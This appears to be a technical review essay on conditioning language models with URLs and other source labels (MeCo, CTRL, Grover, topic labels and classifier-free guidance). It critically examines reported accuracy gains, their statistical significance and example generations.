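Accuracy is easier to test than toxicity because each question has a known right answer, so judging the output doesn't require a classifier. The tests keep the questions the same and change the URL in front of them. In tests by two groups, URLs that suited the questions raised the average score of a URL-conditioned model by about half a point when the prompt also contained five worked examples. With no examples, the domain name of a trivia site raised one score by six points.

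### An invented quiz site for each benchmark

Gao and colleagues used invented domain names for their ten benchmarks, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and www.socialskillsassessment.com for Social IQA. They chose the names without trial and error, to avoid picking ones that just happened to raise the scores. All prompts were five-shot. They compared a model trained with MeCo to a standard one, both with 1.6 billion parameters.

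| Benchmark | What it asks about | MeCo, without and with URL | Standard, without and with URL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 36.3% → 36.3% | 36.1% → 36.1% |
| ARC-Easy | school science | 75.7% → 74.2% | 75.1% → 73.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 44.1% → 44.6% | 42.7% → 42.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 63.8% → 65.2% | 64.8% → 66.1% |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 51.2% → 51.6% | 46.0% → 46.2% |
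| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 38.5% → 40.1% | 35.2% → 37.1% |
| HellaSwag | how a passage continues | 67.3% → 67.6% | 66.7% → 66.6% |
| PIQA | everyday physical tasks | 73.4% → 73.4% | 74.3% → 73.4% |
| Social IQA | social situations | 52.6% → 53.2% | 54.2% → 53.5% |
| WinoGrande | which of two things a sentence refers to | 64.2% → 66.0% | 62.0% → 62.6% |
| Average | | 56.7% → 57.2% | 55.7% → 55.8% |

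The MeCo model's average gain is half of the 1.0 points that the standard model gained from training on 50% more text.

The URLs helped both models about equally on the first six benchmarks in the table, which mostly ask for facts, raising the MeCo model's average score by 0.4 points and the standard model's by 0.3. On the other four, which depend more on everyday reasoning, the MeCo model gained 0.7 points and the standard model lost 0.3, so almost all of the MeCo model's extra benefit came from those four.

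They didn't always help. The name www.sciencestudyquiz.com preceded both sets of ARC questions, and on the easier set both models did worse with it.

### How large a difference chance could produce

Gao and colleagues estimated the noise from three standard models that differ only in the last tenth of their training. The models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points for the ten-task average and 0.9 points for CommonsenseQA alone, so a gain of 0.5 points in the average looks too large to be noise.

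But this spread is the wrong standard for judging a URL's effect, because it measures how much separately trained models differ, whereas the URL test compares one model with itself. All three models also answered the same questions, so the spread can't show how much the scores would change with other questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation across questions data noise and points out that repeated runs on one set of questions will never reveal it.

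If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 55% on the 1,000 questions that Gao and colleagues sampled per benchmark, this is 1.6 points. Comparing two scores on the same questions is more precise than comparing scores on different ones, because many questions are easy or hard in both conditions and cancel out. Suppose that adding a URL corrects $b$ answers and spoils $c$ others. The change in the score, $d$, and its standard error are then

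$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - d^2\right)}$$

Gao and colleagues report only $d$, so estimating the standard error requires assuming how many answers changed. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference is about as large as that of a single score. For a score near 50%, this corresponds to about a quarter of the answers changing between right and wrong. Putting a short URL before the prompt probably changes fewer answers than switching models. If it changes 10%, the standard error on one benchmark is 1.0 points, compared with 1.6 if it changes a quarter.

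The standard error of the average over ten benchmarks is about 0.5 points by Wang's rule, or 0.3 if a tenth of the answers change. A difference usually counts as statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. The gain of 0.5 points is smaller than that under both assumptions, so it could easily be due to chance. No change on an individual benchmark reaches twice its standard error for either model. Gao and colleagues call the MeCo model's gain significant but report no statistical test.

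*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of such tests, recommends reporting standard errors for the differences between models as well as for their scores. Researchers could calculate a standard error for the difference between a model's scores with and without a URL by counting the answers that changed, without running new experiments. That wouldn't show whether a second MeCo model trained in the same way would respond to the same URLs.

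### Six points from a trivia site

The effects were larger when Gao and colleagues removed the worked examples. They tested the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on four benchmarks with a trivia site's domain name, a message board's domain name, or no domain name before the prompt. The last row of the table gives the model's five-shot scores for comparison.

| Prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
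|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| No examples, no URL | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| No examples, www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |
| Five examples, no URL | 75.7% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 51.2% |

The 6.2-point gain on CommonsenseQA is nearly four times its standard error, even under Wang's rule. It is the largest of four gains, and selecting the largest slightly exaggerates the effect, but far too little to explain a gain of this size.

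The other three gains are less certain. OpenBookQA's 4.0-point gain would be significant with 1,000 questions, but every OpenBookQA score in the paper is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that the test had only 500. With 500 questions, the gain falls just short of significance. The trivia site's advantage over the message board is clearer, at 4.0 points or more and at least twice the standard error on every benchmark. A poorly chosen domain can therefore give lower accuracy than a good one, even though the drops from the message board alone could be due to chance on three of the four benchmarks.

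This test did not include a standard model, so the six-point difference shows that the URL changed the MeCo model's answers, but not that training with URLs was necessary. The five-shot results give reason to doubt that it was, since the invented URL raised CommonsenseQA accuracy by 1.4 points for the MeCo model and 1.3 for the standard one. Running the standard model on the same zero-shot prompts would have been an easy way to find out.

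In their introduction, Gao and colleagues credit a six-point improvement in zero-shot commonsense question answering to factquizmaster.com, which they invented, but their results attribute it to www.factmonster.com, which is real. The error remains in the version they published at a 2025 machine learning conference. They list factquizmaster.com only as the URL for OpenBookQA in the five-shot test, where the MeCo model's score rose by 0.4 points. The introduction probably confuses the two similar names. Because the six-point gain came from a real URL, the evidence that invented ones raise accuracy is the uncertain half-point gain from the five-shot test.

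### Fitting labels at EPFL

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues ran a similar five-shot test on their own 1.5-billion-parameter models. They chose a real web page or site by hand for each of nine benchmarks, including www.factmonster.com for the ARC questions and CommonsenseQA, www.reference.com for MMLU, and a Reddit forum for Social IQA. They also tested a model trained with topic and format labels, giving it labels such as "Social Life" and "Knowledge Article". A third model was trained with quality scores, and they always gave it the top score of 5.

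| Label used in training and at inference | Average of nine tasks, without and with label | CommonsenseQA, without and with label |
|---|---|---|
| URL | 47.8% → 48.3% | 46.8% → 47.7% |
| Topic and format | 46.7% → 47.5% | 42.6% → 46.0% |
| Quality score | 46.6% → 47.0% | 41.0% → 44.3% |

All three averages went up, and the half-point gain from the URL matches the Princeton result. Neither result is convincing by itself, but Fan and colleagues used different training data and test software, and real sites, so the agreement makes it more likely that a small benefit exists.

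Most of the gain again came from tasks that don't mainly test factual knowledge. Adding the URL raised scores by 1.3 points on Social IQA and by 1.7 on LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. These two tasks accounted for two-thirds of the total gain. The average gain across CommonsenseQA, MMLU and the two ARC sets was 0.4 points.

The LAMBADA gain may also be partly luck. This model scored 30.8% without a URL and 32.5% with its URL. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues report a mean of 32.4% without a URL over three training runs of the same design. This model therefore seems to have been unusually weak on LAMBADA, and a more typical run might have gained less from a URL.

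The two other kinds of label, topic and format labels and quality scores, helped most on CommonsenseQA, which accounted for nearly all of the quality scores' benefit. But without their labels, the two models did worse on it than the standard model, which scored 45.1%. With them, the model with topic and format labels scored 0.9 points above the standard model, and the one with quality scores 0.8 points below it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from restoring labels the models had come to rely on.

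Fan and colleagues tested only labels that fit the task. They could have separated the benefit of a good label from the benefit of having any label by also giving the quality-score model a score of 3, or by putting a URL about fashion before science questions. The Princeton zero-shot test does separate the two, since the message board's URL lowered all four scores. Evidently, a URL-conditioned model doesn't improve just because the prompt has a URL line like those in its training data.

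Fan and colleagues also trained a MeCo model, but it didn't reproduce the one-point gain that Gao and colleagues had found without a URL in the prompt. Fan and colleagues don't report testing their model with a URL, so the evidence that URLs raise MeCo models' accuracy at inference still comes only from Princeton.

### Announcing a quiz or making the model more truthful

A URL could raise accuracy by indicating that a quiz question follows, by making the model's answers more like those of sources that are more often right or, when the answer varies by country, by indicating which country is meant. Indicating a quiz question has little to do with truthfulness, because a model that has learned where people keep milk can still fail a question about it if it predicts that the text will continue as a conversation.

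The names that Gao and colleagues invented are consistent with this explanation, since all except www.factcheckfun.com contain "quiz", "test" or "assessment". Their scoring method is also consistent with it, because the software ran each task in two formats and kept the better score. In multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks one, usually by its letter. In cloze format, the software compares the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. A model can do badly in multiple-choice format because it doesn't predict that a letter should come next, and a trivia site's URL could fix that without changing what the model treats as true. Gao and colleagues don't say which format produced which score, so adding the URL may also have changed which format scored better.

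This would also explain why URLs did more in zero-shot tests. Take a model that answers 65% of questions correctly when it treats them as a quiz and 45% when it treats them as some other kind of text. These numbers are invented, and a weighted average is simpler than what a real network does, but the averaging account of how URLs work then gives:

| Evidence that the text is a quiz (invented numbers) | Odds, quiz to other text | Accuracy |
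|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 | 55.0% |
| URL | 4 : 1 | 61.0% |
| Five examples | 19 : 1 | 64.0% |
| Five examples and URL | 76 : 1 | 64.7% |

The URL multiplies the odds that the text is a quiz by four, with or without examples. It adds 6.0 points without examples but only 0.7 with them, because the examples have already brought the model's probability that the text is a quiz close to 1.

The real scores differ in the same direction. On all four benchmarks, www.factmonster.com added more in the zero-shot test than the invented names did in the five-shot test. The gains were 6.2 points against 1.4 on CommonsenseQA, for example, and 4.0 against 0.4 on OpenBookQA. The two tests used different domains, so the trivia site may have been a better choice. However, when Fan and colleagues used the same site on CommonsenseQA with five examples, their model gained only 0.9 points.

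The ARC-Easy results fit the quiz explanation less well. Five examples raised the MeCo model's score by 6.1 points, but the trivia site's URL added only 1.1. If both worked by indicating that a quiz follows, the URL should have produced more of the same gain. Perhaps the examples also show how to word an answer, which a domain name can't do. The quality scores are hard to square with the quiz explanation too. The label "Quality Score: 5" doesn't mention questions, but it raised the CommonsenseQA score by 3.3 points even with five examples in the prompt. If that gain wasn't just a repair, something other than format must have contributed.

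The evidence that these URLs make answers more truthful is weak. CommonsenseQA mostly asks about things that few people get wrong or lie about, so a model could imitate an unreliable source and still do well. TruthfulQA is the only benchmark here that tests for falsehoods people repeat. With www.factcheckfun.com before the prompt, the MeCo model's TruthfulQA score rose by 1.6 points, but the standard model's rose by 1.9, and both changes are small enough to be chance.

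TruthfulQA scores are also hard to interpret in models this small. The standard model scored 39.1% after 16 billion tokens of training and 35.2% after 160 billion, while its average over all ten benchmarks rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. The model presumably picked up more misconceptions as it learned more from the web. A higher score can therefore mean that a model knows less, so a gain of one or two points from adding a URL doesn't show that the model is more truthful.

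The zero-shot test can't separate the two explanations because its domains differ in both respects. One is a fairly reliable site with trivia questions, and the other is an unreliable site without them. A better test would use four domains:

| | Quiz site | Not a quiz site |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | www.factmonster.com | en.wikipedia.org |
| Unreliable | an invented site for joke quizzes | boards.4chan.org |

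Write $s$ for the accuracy under each domain, with subscripts $R$ and $U$ for reliable and unreliable, and $Q$ and $N$ for quiz and not quiz. The two effects are then

$$\text{format} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{RQ} - s_{RN}) + (s_{UQ} - s_{UN})\right]$$

$$\text{reliability} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{RQ} - s_{UQ}) + (s_{RN} - s_{UN})\right]$$

They add up to $s_{RQ} - s_{UN}$, the difference between the trivia site and the message board. On CommonsenseQA this difference was 7.3 points, which can't be divided between them without the other two domains. The questions would need to include many common misconceptions, because reliability can only matter where unreliable sources tend to give a different answer.

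A tester could also replace the multiple-choice quiz with pairs of plain sentences, one true and one repeating a popular myth. The tester would put each URL before the sentences and compare the probabilities that the model gives them. If a reliable domain still made the true sentences relatively more probable, the URL would be affecting more than how well the model recognises a quiz format.

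## Changing style, subject and task format, and turning the effect up

A quiz site's URL may raise a model's score by making a quiz format more likely. Source labels can also change the genre, subject and tone of a text. These changes are harder to score because a prompt has many acceptable continuations. Most of the examples and all of the human ratings come from two 2019 models, CTRL and Grover. Both are now obsolete for this purpose, since anyone can ask a chat model for such text. The later EPFL experiments with URLs used GPT-4o as the judge instead of people. They also tried guidance, a way to strengthen a prefix's effect.

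### Genre and task codes in CTRL

CTRL had more than 50 control codes, most of them for a single Reddit forum. Keskar and colleagues gave the 1.63-billion-parameter model the same opening words under different codes:

| Opening words | Code | What CTRL wrote |
|---|---|---|
| A knife | Horror | a scene with a screaming woman and a spider that digs into her foot |
| A knife | Reviews | a four-star product review by someone who bought the knives for a husband |
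| My neighbor is | Relationships | a request for advice about a neighbor who is "a jerk" |
| My neighbor is | Legal | a request for advice about a neighbor who threatens to sue over a pool |
| Anarchism is | Wikipedia | a definition, then the history of the term |
| Anarchism is | Books | an old-fashioned tract in favor of anarchism |

A second code can narrow the first. With no opening words, "Reviews" followed by "Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case.

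Two codes specify a task instead of a genre. Given "Questions" and the line "Q: What is the capital of India?", the model answered New Delhi, then wrote and answered more questions, as base models tend to do. Given "Translation" and an English sentence followed by "French:", it translated the sentence into French, then wrote a new pair of sentences about the European Parliament, whose proceedings were in its training data.

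The layout of the prompt may matter as much as the code. Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL a diet forum's code, then a sentence about losing 10 kilograms labelled "English:", then the label "German:". CTRL translated the sentence and continued in alternating English and German, with the writer thanking everyone who had helped. The labels were therefore enough to start a translation without the "Translation" code. The lines also fitted together better than under that code, which Keskar and colleagues attribute to the translation data consisting of shuffled single lines, while the forum's posts ran over several.

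Tasks also need different sampling from stories. When asked for the capital of Australia, CTRL gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Sydney and Melbourne, so random sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer. Keskar and colleagues therefore chose the top token almost every time. To prevent repetition, they lowered the scores of tokens the model had already generated.

They printed samples but did not report how often the codes worked. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) did, using CTRL as a comparison for its own method, which steered the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 by pushing its activations towards a topic or mood as it generated text. Annotators judged 50.0% of CTRL's texts to be on the intended topic, compared with 11.1% for unsteered GPT-2 and 56.0% for the paper's own method. CTRL's fluency was about the same as unsteered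 GPT-2's, at 3.63 and 3.60 out of 5. The figures for unsteered GPT-2 come from a separate round of comparisons, but the 39-point gap in topic is too wide for that to explain.

CTRL did better on mood. Annotators found the intended positive or negative mood in 76.7% of its texts, compared with 19.3% for unsteered GPT-2. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 CTRL texts, which would make the standard error about 8 points. A classifier trained on film reviews scored CTRL much higher, at 96.6%. CTRL learned its ratings from product reviews, so its texts probably suited the classifier better than they suited people.

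### News articles for a chosen outlet

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained Grover to write news articles so they could study how someone might mass-produce propaganda. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news from the 5,000 outlets that Google News indexed. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters.

Grover represents an article as five fields: domain, date, authors, headline and body. A user fills in some of them and the model generates a missing one. Given a newspaper's domain, a date and a headline, for example, Grover can write the body. It can then generate an author and replace the headline with one that fits the article better. During training, the researchers left out each field 10% of the time and everything except the body 35% of the time. Grover therefore also learned to write without metadata, which MeCo later achieved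 with its cooldown.

Grover predicted the bodies of new articles better when it was given all the metadata. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points. The headline probably accounts for much of the drop because it indicates the subject. Zellers and colleagues report only the combined effect, so the domain's share is unknown.

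They then had people rate mainstream news and propaganda, with 100 articles of each kind by human journalists and 100 by the largest Grover model. Three annotators read each article and gave it 1 to 3 points for style, content and overall trustworthiness. Grover's mainstream news was rated lower than the human articles, but its propaganda was rated more trustworthy than the human originals, at 2.42 against 2.19, a statistically significant difference. Grover's propaganda also mostly stayed on the assigned subject, scoring 2.64 out of 3 for matching the headline, close to the originals' 2.85.

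This result is weaker evidence about the effect of domain names than it seems. Zellers and colleagues describe Grover's propaganda as conditioned on the originals' metadata, which would include their disreputable domains. Yet in the example they print, a Natural News article against water fluoridation reappears under huffingtonpost.com. If they switched domains throughout, the more reputable outlet's style may explain the higher ratings. If they didn't, Grover's articles seemed more trustworthy even under a bad domain, perhaps because Grover had learned most of its style from ordinary news. They could have separated these explanations by generating an article for every headline under both domains.

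For trustworthiness, annotators rated whether the article read as if it came from a source they would trust. The question about content asked only whether the article made sense. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, objected that judging the source in this way increased the risk of measuring style. That is a weakness in a study of disinformation, but the trustworthiness question is close to the right one for testing whether a label changes style.

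Grover's samples can have a convincing style and still contain errors. Its fluoride article calmly calls fluoride the "gold standard" in tooth care, then claims that fluoridation raised tooth decay by 45% in Arizona. An article for the *Guardian* ends by inviting readers to follow the newspaper's opinion section on Twitter, as the real site does, but it calls the festival named in its headline a conference.

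### One prompt under three URLs

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues had their URL-conditioned 1.5-billion-parameter model continue the prompt "Paris is known for" after each of three URLs. They used guidance, which gave the URLs more influence than ordinary conditional inference would.

| URL | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| medicalxpress.com | "150 years of medical excellence", then a list of discoveries that includes insulin and the X-ray |
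| nytimes.com | a numbered list: big, beautiful, rich and old |
| reddit.com | cuisine, fashion, nightlife and cinema, then a community of actors called "REDdit" who act out French film scenes |

Fan and colleagues read the three answers as medical, formal and factual, and casual. The first is certainly medical, but it misplaces the discoveries of insulin, which happened in Toronto, and X-rays, which happened in Würzburg. The second doesn't read much like the *New York Times*, and it wrongly calls Paris the largest city in Europe. The third is chatty, like a forum post, but it also contains the site's name, which the model could have copied from the URL without having learned how people write on Reddit.

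Fan and colleagues printed only one continuation for each URL, and none generated without a URL for comparison. Two of the three begin with "4 things", so the model may have favored a list regardless of the URL. For stronger evidence, readers could try to match many unlabelled continuations to the three URLs, and their accuracy could be compared with the one third expected from guessing.

A URL also mixes subject with form. The medical site changed mostly the subject, and the forum mostly the tone. Fan and colleagues varied the two separately with another model, which was trained on labels for 24 topics and 24 formats. With the format fixed as "Knowledge Article", the model described Paris as known for its economy, its music or its universities, depending on the topic. The differences were subtler, as they acknowledge, when they fixed the topic as "Entertainment" and changed the format. The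 "News Article" label produced text about an opera composer that included his dates, and "Personal Blog" produced gushing praise of a conductor. Under "Spam/Ads", the model promoted fairs at "Les Demoiselles d'Avignon", a painting by Picasso.

Such labels are easier to understand than URLs, but Castillo and colleagues object that with these labels, as with toxicity markers, anyone who later wants to steer along another dimension must start pretraining again. They also argue that existing methods, including those that use URLs, cover only a limited range of text. URLs offer far more choices than a set of 576 topic and format pairs, but a user who wants a medical subject in a forum's tone has to think of a site that combines the two.

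### How guidance works

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score for each possible next token, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Guidance changes the logits. For each new token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model on the text so far without the source prefix, which gives the free logits.
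2. It runs the same model on the same text with the prefix, which gives the conditioned logits.
3. It combines the two sets, using the guidance strength γ:

$$z_{\text{guided}} = z_{\text{free}} + \gamma\,(z_{\text{conditioned}} - z_{\text{free}})$$

4. It applies softmax, samples a token and adds it to both inputs.

In an invented example with only two possible words, the free logits are 2.0 for the first word and 1.0 for the second, and the conditioned logits are 1.5 and 2.0. The URL lowers the first word's logit by 0.5 and raises the second's by 1.0. At γ = 1.5, the guided logits are 2.0 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 and 1.0 + 1.5 × 1.0 = 2.5.

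| Guidance strength γ | First word's logit | Second word's logit | Probability of the second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2% |
| 0 (prefix ignored) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| 1 (ordinary conditional inference) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 62% |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 99% |

A negative γ steers the output away from the source. Guidance runs the model twice per token, which roughly doubles the computation, except when γ is 0 or 1.

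In terms of probabilities, the formula is a weighted product:

$$p_{\text{guided}}(x_i) \;\propto\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \left( \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})} \right)^{\gamma}$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction in brackets equals

$$\frac{p(c \mid x_{<i}, x_i)}{p(c \mid x_{<i})}$$

This is the factor by which adding the token $x_i$ would raise the probability that the text comes from the source $c$. Guidance most increases the probability of words that strongly indicate the source. It has little effect on words that are equally common everywhere, because their factor is near 1. Guidance can therefore make a text more typical of a site than the site's real pages are.

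The method comes from image generation. In an earlier approach, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) traces to Dhariwal and Nichol, a separate classifier pushed the picture towards a label. Ho and Salimans replaced the classifier with a comparison of the image model's own predictions with and without the label. Their version, classifier-free guidance, is now standard in large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

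Dathathri and colleagues had already used a weighted product of the same form for text in 2019. They gave the steered prediction an exponent of 0.8 to 0.95, which kept the text closer to what GPT-2 would have written without steering. Fan and colleagues set γ above 1 to move the text further from the unsteered output.

### Scores from GPT-4o

The GPT-4o grades given earlier for Britannica and a medical news site come from a larger test that also covered guidance. Fan and colleagues had their models write 64 tokens for each of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts. They repeated the evaluation with three random seeds and used γ = 1.5 for guidance. In the table, "trained" means a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with that type of label, and "standard" means one trained without labels. The three scores are for no label, the label with ordinary conditional inference, and the label with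 guidance.

| Prompts | Label | Trained: none, label, guided | Standard: none, label, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | medicalxpress.com | 8.19, 8.14, 8.70 | 7.98, 7.79, 8.12 |
| Health | Health, Knowledge Article | 8.01, 8.26, 9.07 | 7.75, 7.79, 7.66 |
| Health | Quality Score: 5 | 8.20, 8.20, 8.69 | 8.37, 8.22, 8.09 |
| History | britannica.com | 5.70, 5.80, 6.73 | 4.88, 5.60, 6.45 |
| History | History, Knowledge Article | 5.35, 5.23, 7.15 | 5.19, 5.95, 6.04 |
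| History | Quality Score: 5 | 5.36, 5.67, 6.45 | 5.52, 5.68, 7.04 |

The URLs alone barely changed the URL-conditioned model's scores, but guidance raised them above the no-label scores by 0.5 points on health and 1.0 on history. Topic and format labels produced larger gains of 1.1 and 1.8 points. The trained model's guided score was higher than the standard model's in five of the six rows. The exception was the quality score on history, where the standard model scored 7.04 and the trained model 6.45.

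One of the health prompts was "Common causes of balance problems in older people include". With no label, the model trained on topics and formats answered "falls and underlying conditions", although falls usually result from balance problems. GPT-4o scored this answer 5.5. With the label, the answer named medications and ear problems and scored 7.0. With guidance, it listed changes in the inner ear, Parkinson's disease, stroke and several other causes, and scored 9.0.

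Fan and colleagues conclude that training with labels makes a model more steerable. The results on health prompts support this conclusion. Averaged over the three labels, guidance raised the trained models' health scores by 0.7 points and lowered the standard model's by 0.1. On history prompts, however, both kinds of model gained 1.3 points on average, and with Britannica's URL the standard model gained more than the URL-conditioned one (1.6 points against 1.0). The URL-conditioned model still scored higher with Britannica's URL, but only because its score without guidance was higher.

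The smaller differences may also be noise. The standard model's scores with no label vary across the three rows for each subject, from 7.75 to 8.37 on health and from 4.88 to 5.52 on history, even though the model and prompts are the same. If the other scores vary as much, the half-point gain from medicalxpress.com could easily be chance, while the gains from topic and format labels are probably real.

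"Quality Score: 5" improved the standard model by 1.5 points on history, which is odd because that model had never trained with quality scores. Perhaps it had learned what the words mean from ordinary text. Or guidance may improve the writing whatever the label means. It lowers the probability of words that are likely without a label, which are often the most generic ones. It can also make sampling less random, as in the invented example, where the likelier word's probability rose from 62% to 78%. Fan and colleagues could have tested these explanations by guiding with a meaningless prefix, or by lowering the sampling temperature with no prefix.

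The judge scored answers on coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance, but not on resemblance to the source, which limits what the scores can show about style. A good answer could score well without sounding anything like Britannica. Fan and colleagues also chose γ = 1.5 by comparing the judge's scores at several strengths. If they used the same prompts for this comparison as for the reported results, the guided scores are probably a little too high.

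### When guidance is too strong

When a calibrated model gives a word a probability of 62% in many places, the word comes next in about 62% of them. Training pushes both the free and the conditioned predictions toward calibration. Guided probabilities still add up to 100%, but they don't estimate how often a word follows in any real collection of text. In the two-word case, if 62% is right for pages from the chosen site, guidance at γ = 1.5 overstates the word's probability by 16 points.

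For this reason, Fan and colleagues did not use guidance on multiple-choice benchmarks, which compare the probabilities of the possible answers. They could have had the model write out its answers instead, but they considered a base model of 1.5 billion parameters too weak for that. So whether guidance makes a URL-conditioned model more accurate on factual questions remains untested.

One example of the effect of stronger guidance uses the prompt "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with the label "Topic: Fashion & Beauty, Format: Personal Blog" instead of a URL.

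| γ | Reason the model gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | he had killed too many people and become too dangerous | a conflict with the senators |
| 0 | he was trying to become king | a flight to Greece |
| 1 | his assassins feared his power | what the average Roman man wore |
| 2 | "his taste in makeup" | the medicinal uses of makeup |
| 4 | "he wore too much jewelry" | Napoleon, Alexander the Great and royal earrings |

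At γ = 1, the model gave a sensible reason before turning to clothes, but at γ = 2 and above, the reason itself reflected the label. The invented flight to Greece appeared at γ = 0, so guidance does not cause every error. The format label had little visible effect at any strength, and none of the continuations contains the "I" expected in a personal blog.

The label overrode the facts because the formula applies the label's evidence γ times but the prompt's evidence only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the free prediction favors a political reason over a fashionable one by 99 to 1, and that the label makes the fashionable reason ten times as likely relative to the political one. With ordinary conditional inference, the odds are 99 to 10, and the model gives the fashionable reason 9% of the time. At γ = 2, the factor of ten applies twice, so the odds become 99 to 100 and the share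 rises to about 50%. At γ = 4, the share is 99%.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* notes that strong guidance in image generation brings pictures closer to the label but often makes them less varied. In text, steering can reduce fluency. When Dathathri and colleagues pushed GPT-2's activations towards a mood and took the first text it produced, the intended mood became twice as common, but the fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79. Generating several texts and keeping the best raised the rating to 3.29.

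The safe amount of guidance probably depends on how well the label fits the prompt. Fan and colleagues chose γ = 1.5 in a test that paired health prompts with health labels and history prompts with history labels. In that test, strengthening the label mostly made the answers more specific. When the label and prompt don't match, as with Caesar and fashion, the same strength could be enough to change the facts in the answer.

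## What invented and unfamiliar URLs mean to the model

A URL that never occurred in training can still steer a model, because the model can respond to the words in an address as well as to the site it names. The model receives an address as a series of tokens, which are strings common in text. No single token covers www.factquizmaster.com, so the tokenizer splits the name into shorter strings, probably "fact", "quiz" and "master". Many real sites use these words in their names, and the model has trained on some of their pages.

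### Recalling a site and reading its name

Recall means using what the model learned from pages on that exact domain, while reading means using what it learned from other sites with similar words in their names. Among the fifty most common domains in Gao and colleagues' training corpus, DCLM, the names www.physicsforums.com and www.fanfiction.net describe what the sites contain, but gizmodo.com and kotaku.com don't. The name www.fool.com is misleading, because the site gives investment advice.

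For two types of source, $a$ and $b$, the URL's likelihood ratio splits roughly into these two parts:

$$\frac{p(c \mid a)}{p(c \mid b)} \approx r_{\text{site}} \times \prod_{w} r_w$$

Each $r_w$ compares how often the word $w$ occurs in the names of the two types of site. The factor $r_{\text{site}}$ is whatever the model has learned about the domain beyond the words in its name. Suppose, for illustration, that "fool" in a name favors jokes over investment advice by 10 to 1, but that the model has learned a site factor of 1 to 1,000 from pages on www.fool.com. The URL then favors investment advice by 100 to 1. For an invented site such as www.dailyfool.com, $r_{\text{site}}$ is 1, so the URL favors jokes by 10 to 1. A real network won't multiply these factors neatly, but the formula helps work out what each experiment can test.

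The model sees many unfamiliar domain names during training. The fifty most common domains in DCLM supply only about 4% of its documents. The most frequent 2% of domains, each with more than roughly 100 documents, cover 65% of the data, so the other 98% supply about a third, with few documents each. When a page from one of these smaller sites comes up, the model has seen little or nothing else from the site, so the site's name is the only useful part of the label. The model is in much the same position when it sees an invented domain.

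The accuracy tests don't separate the effect of recalling a site's pages from the effect of reading the words in its URL. The largest gain came from www.factmonster.com, a real site that also has "fact" in its name. It isn't among the fifty most common domains, so the model may have had few of its pages to recall. The invented URL that Gao and colleagues used for HellaSwag, www.wikihowquiz.com, also mixes the two effects, because it contains the name of wikiHow, a real site that supplied many of the benchmark's passages.

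### Invented pages on real news sites

The most vivid examples of a model reading an address come from CTRL. Keskar and colleagues gave it the code "Links" and then one of seven URLs that they had made up to look like news addresses:

| Invented address | What CTRL wrote about |
|---|---|
| cnn.com/2007/09/20/us-president-meets-british-pm | George W. Bush and Tony Blair discussing Iraq |
| cnn.com/2014/09/20/us-president-meets-british-pm | Barack Obama meeting David Cameron |
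| cnn.com/2018/09/20/us-president-meets-british-pm | Donald Trump meeting Theresa May |
| cnn.com/09/20/2018/star-spotted | a rare astronomical object |
| etonline.com/09/20/2018/star-spotted | Winona Ryder out with friends in Manhattan |
| cnn.com/style/09/20/2018/george-clooney-interview | George Clooney's acting career |
| cnn.com/politics/09/20/2018/george-clooney-interview | George Clooney on the Trump administration |

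The first three addresses don't name a leader, so CTRL had to combine "us-president" with the year to get Bush, Obama or Trump. Similarly, "star" led to astronomy on a general news site and to an actress on an entertainment site.

CTRL also drew on recall of CNN's pages, evidently reproducing their look and how it changed over the years. Four of the six CNN texts open with "JUST WATCHED", a label from the site's video player, while the 2007 text opens with "LONDON, England (CNN)", the way CNN began its reports at the time.

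The generated text matched the dates in the URLs only approximately. Blair had left office in June 2007, so the prime minister in September was Gordon Brown. The 2018 text announces Trump and May's first meeting, but they had met in January 2017. But the article about Clooney's career correctly gives its date as a Thursday, which the address doesn't state. CTRL also handled dates that put the month first, although CNN's own addresses normally put the year first.

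Keskar and colleagues selected these examples and printed one text for each URL, so the examples don't show how often the method fails. More importantly, only the paths in these URLs are new. CTRL trained on a large amount of news, almost certainly including CNN pages. The examples are therefore good evidence that a model can follow a new path on a known site, but they provide little evidence about how it handles a site it has never seen.

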